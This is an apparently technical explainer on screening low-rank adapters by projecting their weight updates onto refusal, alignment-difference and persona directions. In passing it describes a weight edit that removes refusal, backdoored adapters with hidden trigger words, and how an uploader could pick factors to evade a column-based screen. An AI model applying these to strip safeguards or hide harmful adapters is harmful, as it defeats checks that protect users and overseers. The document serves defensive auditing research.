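# Screening low-rank adapters by projecting their weight updates onto safety-relevant directions

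## What an adapter changes and why one would inspect its weights

A low-rank adapter is a small set of weight changes added to a trained language model to customise it, for example to answer medical questions or write in a company's house style. Adapters take little compute to train and are easy to share. Some of them weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, whether or not the person who trained them intended it. Screeners can look for such adapters without running the model by measuring how much of the weight change lies along directions that earlier research has tied to safety behaviour. Examples include a direction linked to refusal and the difference between a chat model's weights and those of the base model it was trained from.

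### Weights, fine-tuning and low-rank updates

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Most of its computation is multiplying these vectors by weight matrices, which are tables of numbers learned in training. A matrix W with d rows and k columns turns a vector x of k entries into a vector Wx of d entries. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on new examples, which changes W to W + ΔW. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W, and it produces a second model as large as the first.

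Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper form of the same thing, low-rank adaptation. They freeze the original matrix and write the change as a product of two thin ones:

ΔW = (α/r)BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, r is the rank, and α is a constant that the trainer chooses. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so ΔW is zero at first.

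Full fine-tuning of a 4096 by 4096 matrix adjusts 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-8 adapter adjusts 65,536, or 1/256 as many, split equally between B and A. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank times the sum of the input and output widths. Hu and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices of GPT-3 at rank 4, which shrank the file for each customised version from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred versions then fit in about 354 GB, including the shared base model, instead of 35 TB. When they adapted both kinds of matrix, even rank 1 came close to the best result on their two test tasks.

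An operator can add ΔW to the original weights, so that the customised model runs as fast as the original, and can later subtract it. A screener who receives only the merged weights can recover ΔW, apart from rounding, by subtracting the published base weights.

The factors A and B on their own are poor measures of an adapter's change, because doubling B and halving A leaves their product unchanged. The scaling also differs between adapters, since some configuration files use α/√r instead of α/r. With α = 16 and r = 64, α/√r is 2 and α/r is 0.25, an eightfold difference in the size of the change. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, therefore measure the reconstructed product with its scaling included, and "adapter update" below always means this scaled product.

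### The geometry of an update

A two-by-two update ΔW with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0) is enough to introduce the tools. It maps the input (1, 0) to (3, 4), a vector of length 5, and maps (0, 1) to zero. Its output therefore depends only on the horizontal component of the input and is always a multiple of (3, 4).

The singular value decomposition brings any matrix into this form. It writes ΔW as a sum of terms σuvᵀ, where v is an input direction and u an output direction, both of length one, and the singular value σ is the factor by which ΔW scales v when mapping it to the direction u. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. A two-by-two matrix turns the circle of all inputs of length one into an ellipse whose longer half-axis has length σ₁ and points along u₁, and v₁ is the input that maps to the end of that half-axis. The matrix in the example has rank one, so its second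 singular value is zero and the ellipse collapses into a line segment from (−3, −4) to (3, 4). A rank-8 update on a space of 4096 dimensions has at most eight singular values above zero, and it maps every input perpendicular to its eight v's to zero.

The v's (the right singular vectors) are the input directions an update reads from, and the u's (the left singular vectors) are the output directions it writes to. Finding them takes little computation, even for wide matrices. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, factor B and A separately and combine the pieces into an r-by-r core matrix (8 by 8 at rank 8), which has the same non-zero singular values as the full update.

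The size of an update is usually measured by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The example has norm √(9 + 16) = 5. The Frobenius inner product compares two updates by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, treating each matrix as one long vector. Dividing it by both norms gives a cosine between −1 and 1, which measures how closely the two updates align. Against a reference matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), the example has an inner product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6. Against a matrix with rows (0, 3) and (0, 4), the inner product is zero because the two updates read perpendicular inputs, even though they write along the same line. The inner product can be nonzero only if the updates overlap in both the inputs they read and the outputs they write.

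Orthogonal projection splits a vector into a part along a chosen direction and a part perpendicular to it. For example, projecting (3, 4) onto the horizontal axis gives (3, 0) and leaves the perpendicular part (0, 4). Projecting the output side of the example update onto the horizontal direction keeps the row (3, 0) and sets the other row to zero, which preserves 9 of the original 25 units of squared norm, or 36%. To project onto a subspace spanned by several directions, one collects perpendicular unit vectors that span it as the columns of a matrix U and multiplies the update by UUᵀ.

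Hu and colleagues applied these tools to their own adapters. They trained the same adapter twice from different random starts and found that the two runs shared some of their leading input directions, whereas two random matrices shared none. They also projected GPT-3's original query matrix onto the directions of a rank-4 update. The projection had a norm of 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 6.91 for the update itself. They interpreted this to mean that the adapter had amplified features which the model already contained but made little use of. Screening depends on something like this being true, because comparing an update's directions with a fixed reference would be pointless if training picked them arbitrarily.

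### Reading from and writing to the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (the MLP), which works on each token separately. In many recent models, the two parts together contain seven weight matrices in each layer, and an adapter can change any subset of them. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes an adapter that changes all seven and was trained to make a model refuse harmful requests.

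| Matrix | Input side lies in | Output side lies in |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value | Residual stream | The attention heads' own spaces |
| Attention output | The heads' combined results | Residual stream |
| Gate, up | Residual stream | The MLP's inner layer |
| Down | The MLP's inner layer | Residual stream |

The table limits what a screener can compare with what. A direction in the residual stream can meet the input side of five of these matrices and the output side of the other two. Comparing it with the output side of a query update would be a mistake even where the widths happen to match, because the coordinates mean different things. (There is a smaller complication on the reading side: the layer rescales the stream before the matrices receive it, and an exact comparison has to take that into account.)

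Many adapters don't modify the attention output and down matrices, which write to the residual stream. For example, the adapters in *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a defence that projects weight updates, modify only the query and value matrices. Such an adapter still alters the residual stream indirectly. A changed value vector passes through the unmodified attention output matrix, and a changed query alters which tokens the model attends to. A screen confined to the attention output and down matrices would have no updates to score in such an adapter.

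### Why an operator needs a check at all

Training an adapter takes little expertise. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that it takes two extra commands in Hugging Face's PEFT library, and common serving software runs the result directly. Most people publish their adapters on Hugging Face's hub, which holds hundreds of thousands of them, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026). After filtering, that study still had 958 usable adapters for a single model, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, with varying ranks and target matrices. Commercial services also have many adapters to manage, though on a smaller scale. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that a typical serving system keeps thousands on its servers.

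This is more than a storage problem, because customisation often weakens the model's safety training, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions, had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5, and counted the share that received the worst grade. After one pass over Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset with no harmful purpose, that share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Deliberate attacks were far more effective. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

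The Llama figures come from full fine-tuning, so they may not apply to adapters. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tests LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and reports substantial safety losses in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though smaller ones than after training on harmful data. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), however, harmless LoRA training raised the refusal rate of a 3B Llama model from 82% to 95%. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared several tuning methods and base models and found that safety did not consistently rise or fall overall. Only Gemma lost safety significantly on average.

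Published models vary in the same way. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared eight public relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the original and found an average loss of 4.9 points on its safety scale, with individual results ranging from a loss of 17.5 to a gain of 6.2. The raw base model, which is not a fine-tune of the chat model, had the largest loss, and without it the average loss falls to about 3.1. The group also includes models whose makers deliberately made them less safe. The paper's Qwen group showed no average loss. So harmless training data does weaken refusals in some cases, perhaps many, but an operator cannot identify those cases from the dataset's name or the maker's good intentions, and each adapter needs its own check.

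The obvious way to check an adapter is to load it and ask the model harmful questions. Han and Takahashi's test suite contains 12,538 prompts across 15 benchmarks, so running it on a thousand adapters would produce some 12.5 million answers to grade. An operator could reduce that work by using a few hundred prompts per adapter. The larger problem is that no practical set of prompts will contain a trigger that only the attacker knows. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that each ended in three nonsense words, mixed with 100 ordinary safety examples. On test instructions without those words, the resulting model gave the most harmful grade of answer 4.2% of the time and would have passed for safe. With the words appended, the rate was 63.3%.

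Inspecting the training data instead is rarely possible, since hubs seldom have it, and a dataset like Alpaca would pass inspection anyway.

### What the weights can and cannot show

An adapter file contains all of the adapter's weights, so a hub can inspect them at upload. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, calls behavioural evaluation "expensive, slow, gameable, and invasive" and presents weight inspection as the alternative. In principle, inspection can work even when a behaviour has a hidden trigger, because the weight update ΔW must encode whatever the adapter does in response to that trigger.

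In early work, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues summarised each adapter by 20 statistics from the attention updates of one layer. A simple classifier using these statistics correctly sorted all 50 harmless and 50 backdoored test adapters in each of three model families. But the test adapters were made with the same recipes as those used to train the classifier, and the simulated attacker did not try to evade it. Paul also obtained perfect scores among adapters trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. But when he applied the same classifier to adapters built by writing steering vectors straight into the weights, it rated every one of them healthier than every harmful adapter of the first kind. A pattern learned from one way of making adapters can thus fail completely on another. A projection screen avoids part of this problem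 because it computes its score from a fixed reference direction, without labelled adapters, but the problem returns when one has to decide how high a score is alarming.

Adapters can also fail for mundane reasons. An update works as intended only on the base model it was trained for, and Aharon and colleagues found an adapter listed for Llama 3.1 whose own configuration file named Llama 3. Another had a total norm of 0.02, compared with 1.07 to 16.62 for the four they accepted, and had no measurable effect. Cosine similarity would score that adapter like any other because it divides out the norm. Only 7.5% of the 80 public adapters they sampled passed checks for both a matching base model and a non-trivial norm. Both checks should come before any projection, but neither can detect harmful content, so a backdoored adapter with an ordinary norm and the right base model would pass.

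A deeper limit of inspecting weights is that behaviour also depends on the inputs. An update has an effect only when a prompt produces a vector with some component along the update's input side. The adapter file doesn't record how often real prompts do this or how later layers transform the result. Paul looked for a direct link between we| changes and activations by training probes on the model's internal activations to tell two training objectives apart, then comparing the probes' directions with the output sides of the updates in the same layer. The largest cosine was about 0.098. He considers this near-perpendicularity a natural effect of the many nonlinear steps between a weight change and an activation. However, his adapters change only query and value matrices, whose output sides do not lie in the residual stream, so a low cosine with a direction found there would be likely in any case.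 The comparison did not test how well the input sides would have matched.

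## Choosing the reference direction

Every projection screen compares an adapter update with a reference chosen beforehand. Some references are directions in the residual stream. Researchers find these by running the model on contrasting prompts and comparing its activations (the vectors it computes along the way). Other references are differences between two sets of weights, which require only subtraction once both sets exist. The choice matters because each reference reflects more than safety, and because high overlap is a warning sign for some references and reassuring for others.

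### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters for a direction that controls whether the model refuses. They averaged the residual stream over 128 harmful instructions from three public collections, did the same for 128 harmless instructions from Alpaca, and subtracted:

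r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Each combination of a layer and a token position between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the answer gives a different r. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such positions, so there are 160 candidates.

Arditi and colleagues chose among the candidates by testing each one on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. They estimated the chance of a refusal without generating full answers, using the probability that the answer would start with a token typical of refusals, such as "I" for Llama-3. They chose the direction whose removal lowered that estimate most on harmful prompts, among those that met three conditions. Adding the direction had to raise the average log-odds of refusal on harmless prompts above zero. Removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged.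 It also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction from the last layers may encode little more than the first word of a refusal. The search took about an hour for the largest models.

The selected direction came from layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3 8B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B, so there is no standard depth to search. Adding the direction raised the average log-odds of refusal to 7.68 in Llama-3 8B but only to 0.13 in Llama-3 70B, which barely met the selection criterion. Anyone repeating the procedure on a new model should check these values before relying on the direction.

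Arditi and colleagues then ablated the direction in the running model by replacing every residual-stream vector x with x − r̂r̂ᵀx, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. They did this at all layers and all tokens, which removed the component along r̂. On 100 harmful instructions that the models had almost always refused, the ablation reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. Adding r at the layer it came from made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

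Their last step matters most for screening, because it turns the ablation into a weight change. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they replaced W by W − r̂r̂ᵀW. The update is therefore

ΔW = −r̂(r̂ᵀW)

This is a rank-one update, and its output side is exactly r̂. On 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, the edit raised the share of successful attacks on Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%. On Llama-2 7B, the share rose from zero to 22.6% with the default system prompt and to 79.9% without one. Most scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. A weight change that lies wholly along the reference direction can therefore remove refusal. An adapter confined to the layers' own matrices could reproduce most of the edit, but not its change to the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors.

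What the direction represents is less clear. The two sets of prompts differ in subject matter as well as in whether the model refuses them, and Arditi and colleagues concede that r might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. One of their experiments suggests that it stands for refusal, though they tested only one string on one small model. When they appended a string of characters that makes Qwen 1.8B comply, activity along the direction fell to about the level of harmless prompts, although the requests were as harmful as before. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later found a harmfulness direction at the instruction itself and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. They also found that some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.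 Since Arditi and colleagues take their candidates from the tokens after the instruction, their direction probably captures refusal more than harmfulness.

A screener can also change which prompts are contrasted. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not, all from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with safety labels, and computes a separate direction for each layer. This ties the reference direction more closely to the model's behaviour, but subject matter still has some influence because the refused prompts are presumably more blatant.

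Refusal may also have more than one direction. *Minionese* describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found multi-dimensional cones of directions that can all mediate refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and finds them geometrically distinct. The directions for refusals on safety or policy grounds are closer to one another than to those for refusals of tasks the model cannot do. Adding any of these directions moved the model along roughly the same trade-off between refusing too little and too much, but ablation left other components of refusal in place. An adapter could thus weaken refusal through a component that a single r̂ misses. Using the span of several refusal directions as the reference would reduce that risk, but more harmless updates would overlap with the larger subspace by chance.

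### The alignment difference

Hsu and colleagues build the reference for Safe LoRA from weights alone. For each matrix they compute

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

By default, the aligned model is a developer's chat model and the unaligned model is the corresponding base model. Computing the direction from them doesn't require prompts or running either model, but the developer must have published both checkpoints, and the chat model must have been trained from that base model.

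V is as large as W, and its columns may span nearly the whole output space, in which case an exact projection onto all of them would remove almost nothing. Hsu and colleagues still use all of V, though their faster variant gives V's stronger directions more weight. Others keep only the leading part. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) take the singular value decomposition of V and keep the top k directions, with k set as a fraction of the matrix's smaller dimension. They describe these as right singular vectors, but their formulas use the left ones, which lie in the output space. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) keep a set of output directions and a set of input directions, each large enough to hold 95% of V's squared norm. They call these subspaces "practical proxies" for the directions that matter to alignment.

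V is only a proxy for safety alignment, because it contains every change between the base model and the chat model. Hsu and colleagues describe it as containing instruction tuning as well as safety training. The chat model also learned to take turns, follow a format and answer in a certain style, and subtraction cannot separate these changes from the safety training. How much of V concerns safety will depend on the model's developer. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, a defence that merges risky layers with safer ones, warn that some instruct models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct, are not safety-aligned at all. They also found that unmodified chat models differed in how often they gave unsafe answers on DirectHarm, a set of harmful prompts, with rates of 5.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 11.3% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 18.2% for Qwen-2-7B-Instruct.

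Hsu and colleagues tested whether a base model, which has never had safety training, can stand in for an unsafe model that has lost it. They made a second V by subtracting the weights of a chat model they had fine-tuned on a few harmful samples. They used each V to project adapters trained on purely harmful data, and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of the answers in 11 categories. The two sets of grades were "extremely close", and both were low.

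This supports using the base model for convenience, but it is weaker evidence about what V contains. The second V is constructed as a harmful update with its sign reversed, and projection onto a subspace ignores sign. One might therefore expect another harmful adapter to lie largely inside that subspace and remain just as harmful after projection. The low grades suggest that something besides direction affected the results, perhaps that the projection shrank the adapters.

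Djuhera and colleagues ran a related check on Qwen-2 while reproducing Safe LoRA. They built one reference with the base model and another with a model tuned on 500 safety examples. Most of the adapter projections were identical, and they attribute the remaining differences mainly to the scale of the threshold. They also write that "using an off-the-shelf instruct model is not sufficient", but they give no figures and don't say which model the instruct model replaced. This remark seems to conflict with the rest of the passage, where they describe instruct models as already well aligned, and with their main experiments, where they build V from the instruct and base models. The check is some evidence that the base model and a safety-tuned model lead to similar decisions on one model family, but the remark about instruct models is too unclear to act on.

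### Safety-only tuning and safety-critical ranks

One can keep the rest of chat training out of the reference by training for safety alone. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned five base models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters on the BeaverTails entries labelled safe, then subtracted the base weights from the fine-tuned weights. They intend this difference to capture refusal and harmlessness without general instruction following. It probably includes some instruction following anyway, because a base model trained on questions and answers also learns to answer questions. They compare this difference with harmful updates learned from the unsafe entries of the same dataset, so the two could overlap because of shared topics and format.

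Training a reference adapter from the chat model avoids the step from base to chat. Djuhera and colleagues trained such adapters for merging, using 100 to 2,500 examples that pair harmful prompts with safe answers. A screener could use the resulting update as a reference, but more data did not always help. For Qwen-2, the share of unsafe answers on DirectHarm fell from 18.2% to 15.5% with 100 examples and to 6.8% with 500, then rose to 9.2% with 2,500. Such a reference therefore needs its own behavioural test before anyone measures other adapters against it.

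The same construction works in reverse. RESTA, an earlier defence that Djuhera and colleagues reproduced, fine-tunes a model on harmful data and flips the sign of the update to obtain a safety vector. The choice of data made a large difference. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers to 38.3% of the DirectHarm prompts after training on AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, and to 94.0% after training on HarmfulQA, another collection. Two screeners who refer to "the harmful direction" for this model could therefore mean very different updates.

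Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to locate safety in the weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, they identified neurons and "ranks" (low-rank components of weight matrices) that were critical to safety. Arditi and colleagues summarise the result as showing that removing these parts can degrade a model's safety while preserving its usefulness. This encouraged the idea of a separable safety region, but Safe LoRA and the projection defences modelled on it took their directions from V instead. Ponkshe and colleagues doubt that such a region exists.

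### Persona directions

An adapter can damage more than refusal. Fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or reckless medical advice, sometimes makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. An adapter that causes this may leave ordinary refusals largely intact, so a screener might also want a reference direction for the kind of character the model adopts.

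Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracts reference directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct without any harmful fine-tuning. The model first writes a response under a neutral system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation). It then processes that response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful and cautious. The response tokens are identical, so any difference in the activations must come from the description. Nadaf averages this difference over the response, repeats the procedure for 12 pairs of descriptions, and keeps the four leading directions of the averaged differences. This gives a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream for each of four subject areas. The four subspaces overlap strongly enough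 for Nadaf to extract a shared core.

A reckless speaker may also sound different from a cautious one, so Nadaf measured how much the persona core reflects style. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), the persona core's overlap is 0.182 with a core built from contrasts in style and 0.097 with one built from contrasts in topic. Random subspaces of the same size would overlap at about 0.0016. The style component is therefore small but real, and an adapter that only changes a model's tone would register on this reference to some extent. Nadaf also found that adding the subspace to the untouched model induced misalignment, which is causal evidence that the subspace matters. But all of that evidence comes from one model, and anyone screening adapters for another model would have to repeat the extraction and the tests.

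Nadaf also builds a "write core" in weight space from the updates of published adapters known to cause misalignment. Building it requires such adapters, whereas the persona subspace requires only a chat model and some system prompts.

### Which side of which matrix

A refusal or persona direction r̂ lies in the residual stream, so it can be compared with only one side of each matrix, either its input or its output. The attention output and down matrices write to the stream, so the relevant quantity for them is r̂ᵀΔW, a row vector whose entries give how strongly the update writes along r̂ for each coordinate of its input. The query, key, value, gate and up matrices read from the stream, so the relevant quantity for them is ΔWr̂, the change in the update's output when the stream moves one unit along r̂.

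The screener has to keep track of which side of the update r̂ multiplies, because the wrong product raises no error when the matrix is square. The two legitimate comparisons also mean different things. An update that writes along r̂ can push the model towards or away from refusing, while one that reads along r̂ responds to a refusal signal already present, for instance by changing where the model attends once it has begun to treat a request as harmful.

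Before a reading matrix receives the stream, the layer divides the vector by its overall size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The division changes only the vector's length, which doesn't affect cosines, but the gains change its direction. A screener should therefore multiply r̂ by the gains, coordinate by coordinate, before comparing it with the input side. For example, if r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and the gains are 2 and 1, the matrix receives a vector along (1.2, 0.8), whose cosine with r̂ is about 0.94. Some older architectures also subtract the mean of the coordinates first, in which case the screener should do the same to r̂. Arditi and colleagues leave normalisation out of their description, which is fine for their purpose because they edit only the weights of matrices that write to the stream.

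Arditi and colleagues take r̂ from one layer and remove it from all of them, which is a reason to compare a single r̂ with the writing matrices at every depth. For reading matrices, using a separate direction for each layer, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* does, seems safer because the direction found in a later layer may not yet be present in an earlier one.

Weight differences avoid the mismatch. V for a query matrix has the same shape and coordinates as an adapter's update to that matrix, so a screener can compare them on either the input or the output side. This matters because many adapters, including those of Hsu and colleagues and of Djuhera and colleagues, change only query and value matrices, and r̂ can be compared directly only with the input sides of those updates. For the value matrix, a screener can multiply the update, head by head, by the unmodified attention output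 matrix to find what the change would write to the residual stream. This doesn't work for a query update, because it acts by changing which tokens the model attends to.

| Reference | What it takes to build | Where a screener can apply it | Overlap that raises suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | Chat model; harmful and harmless prompts | Output side of attention output and down; input side of the other five | High |
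| Alignment difference V | Chat and base weights | Both sides of every matrix | Low, on Safe LoRA's reading |
| Safety-only difference | Safety examples and a training run | Both sides of every matrix that the training changed | Depends on the assumption |
| Persona subspace | Chat model; contrasting system prompts | As for the refusal direction | High |

### Two opposite readings of overlap

Hsu and colleagues treat low overlap with V as dangerous. They compare each update with its projection onto V and replace the update with the projection if the two differ too much. They hypothesise that departure from V is the root cause of safety loss in fine-tuning. The method assumes that subtracting an unaligned model's weights from an aligned model's weights isolates something related to safety, and that an update within the resulting subspace will preserve safety.

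That assumption can fail in two ways. An adapter that teaches a new skill may need directions that chat training never used, and it will then look dangerous even if it is harmless. More worryingly, a dangerous adapter may look safe. An adapter that reversed the leading directions of V would move the model back towards its base, but Safe LoRA's rule would pass it, because projection ignores sign and the update would still lie inside V's subspace.

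If the reference is a refusal direction r̂, a screener treats high overlap as a sign of danger. The best argument for this is the weight edit of Arditi and colleagues, which removes refusal and lies entirely along r̂. But using overlap as a screen means assuming that other harmful adapters work similarly and that harmless ones mostly make little change along r̂. An adapter that gives the model a reckless persona, or weakens refusal through some other component, could score low. An adapter trained to make the model refuse more could also change the weights along r̂, with the opposite effect, so a score that ignores the sign would flag it too.

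The two readings can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same adapter. If chat training taught the model to refuse partly by changing what it writes along r̂, then r̂ lies partly inside the output side of V. An adapter that cancels this writing would overlap strongly with both references. The refusal screen would flag the adapter, while Safe LoRA's rule would count the same overlap in the adapter's favour. A screener who has both references can estimate how likely this conflict is by projecting r̂ onto V's leading output directions, for each attention output and down matrix, and measuring how much of r̂ remains.

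Ponkshe and colleagues tested both assumptions on the same subspace. One of their projections keeps only the part of an update inside that subspace, which should preserve safety if Hsu and colleagues are right. The other removes that part, which should help if harmful training damages safety through changes inside the subspace.

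## Computing the overlap score

An overlap score is the size of the part of an adapter update that lies along a reference, divided by the size of the whole update. The formula depends on whether the reference is a residual-stream direction, a difference between two sets of weights, or a subspace. Each formula gives one number per adapted matrix.

### Formulas for each kind of reference

Take a direction r̂ of length one in the residual stream and an update to a matrix that writes to the stream. The score is

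‖r̂ᵀΔW‖ / ‖ΔW‖_F

The numerator is the length of the row vector r̂ᵀΔW, which is zero if the update writes nothing along r̂. The score is 1 if the update writes only along r̂, as in the weight edit that Arditi and colleagues used to remove refusal. In the earlier example with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), r̂ = (1, 0) gives the row vector (3, 0) and a score of 3/5, or 0.6. For a matrix that reads from the residual stream, the numerator is ‖ΔWr̂‖ instead, and the screener first adjusts r̂ for the layer's gains and rescales it to length one.

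If the reference is the alignment difference V, the score is the cosine between the two matrices:

⟨ΔW, V⟩ / (‖ΔW‖_F ‖V‖_F)

The overlap score runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means the adapter moves the matrix further in the direction from the base model to the chat model, and a negative value means it moves the matrix back towards the base model.

A screener can compute this without building the full update. Write b₁, b₂ and so on for the columns of B, and a₁, a₂ and so on for the rows of A, turned into columns. Then

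⟨ΔW, V⟩ = (α/r)(b₁ᵀVa₁ + b₂ᵀVa₂ + … )

with one term for each unit of rank, so a rank-8 adapter needs eight multiplications of V by a vector. The norm is just as easy. One multiplies the entries of BᵀB by the matching entries of AAᵀ (both are 8 by 8 here), adds the results, takes the square root and multiplies by α/r. The scaling cancels within each ratio, but the screener still needs it to compare the sizes of updates or to pool matrices whose scaling differs.

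For a subspace, Ponkshe and colleagues use the energy-kept ratio

‖UUᵀΔW‖_F² / ‖ΔW‖_F²

where the columns of U are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. With k = 1, this is the square of the score for a single direction, so the example above scores 0.36 on one scale and 0.6 on the other. Anyone comparing published numbers has to check which scale they use.

The ratio works for any subspace of the output space. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025), a method for preserving alignment during fine-tuning, splits an update into the same two parts but takes its directions from the Fisher information matrix. This matrix averages products of loss gradients, and its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which small weight changes affect the loss most. Unlike V, the Fisher matrix requires data and gradient computations.

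A score that projects only the output side cannot distinguish an update that acts on the same inputs as V from one that acts on entirely different inputs. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues therefore use both their output and input directions to split each update into four blocks. One block lies inside both subspaces, one lies outside both, and each of the other two lies inside only one. Because the blocks are perpendicular, their squared norms add up to that of the update. If the reference subspaces are the horizontal axis on each side, the example has 9 of its 25 units of squared norm in the block inside both. The other 16 are in the block inside the input subspace but outside the output subspace.

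Ponkshe and colleagues also use a measure that compares two subspaces without regard to how strongly an update uses each direction. They keep as many leading output directions of each matrix as they need to reach a chosen share of its squared norm, collect them as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, and compute

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖_F² / min(k₁, k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions kept. The result, which they call mode subspace overlap, is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. It can differ greatly from the energy-kept ratio. Suppose an update has singular values of 10 and 1, and the reference is a single direction equal to the update's weaker output direction. The energy-kept ratio is 1/101, or about 1%. Mode subspace overlap is 1 if the screener keeps both of the update's directions and 0 if a 95% cutoff discards the weaker one. For screening, the energy-kept ratio seems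 the better default because it doesn't jump when a cutoff admits one more direction.

### Why the score has to use the product

Different columns of B can produce the same weight update, so the score does not compare r̂ with those columns, although doing so would be simpler. *W2T* (2026) and *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) both note that for any invertible matrix G with as many rows as the adapter's rank, the factors BG and G⁻¹A have the same product as B and A. The model therefore behaves identically with either pair.

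A score computed from the factors B and A can change greatly even when their product, the weight update, stays the same. For example, if B and A are both the two-by-two identity matrix, the update is also the identity, and the second column of B, (0, 1), has a cosine of 0 with the reference (1, 0). If the columns of B are instead (1, 0) and (10, 1), and the rows of A are (1, −10) and (0, 1), the update is still the identity, but the second column's cosine with the reference is 0.995. The score computed from the product is 1/√2, or about 0.71, in both cases.

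Removing a single component from the factors is just as arbitrary. Deleting the second column of B and the second row of A removes a matrix of norm 1 in the original version but norm 10.05 in the rewritten version, which is seven times the norm of the whole update. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, deleting one component can change the product by any amount at or above the product's smallest non-zero singular value, depending only on the choice of factors. An uploader could therefore choose factors that hide an adapter from a screen that scores the columns of B, without changing the adapter's behaviour.

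Another problem with scoring A alone is that A is initialized randomly. If training changes A only slightly, a comparison of its rows with r̂ would mostly reflect their random initial values.

The singular value decomposition of the product avoids the ambiguity. *GPart* (2026) notes that this decomposition is unique when all the singular values differ, except that the two vectors in any pair can both change sign. The space spanned by B's columns also stays the same under every G, and *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* compares adapters through perpendicular unit vectors that span it. That comparison is valid, but it shows only which directions an update can write to. How strongly the update writes to each direction also depends on A.

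The screener has to compute a new score for a merged adapter, because the scores of the two original adapters don't determine it. Adding the adapters' factors separately gives (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which contains the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ as well as the two original updates. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), several merging options in Hugging Face's library combine factors, while the variants with "svd" in their names combine full updates.

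Rounding can remove much of an update before a screener recovers it from merged weights. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so merging erases any change below about 0.00006 to a weight of that size. A 4096 by 4096 update with a norm of 0.1 has a typical entry of about 0.00002, so most of its effect on such weights would be lost. The score would then describe the merged model correctly, but it could differ from the adapter's own score.

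### What chance alone produces

A score as small as 0.05 can be well above chance in a space of 4096 dimensions. The baseline for mode subspace overlap below comes from Ponkshe and colleagues. The other baselines are elementary calculations, not published results.

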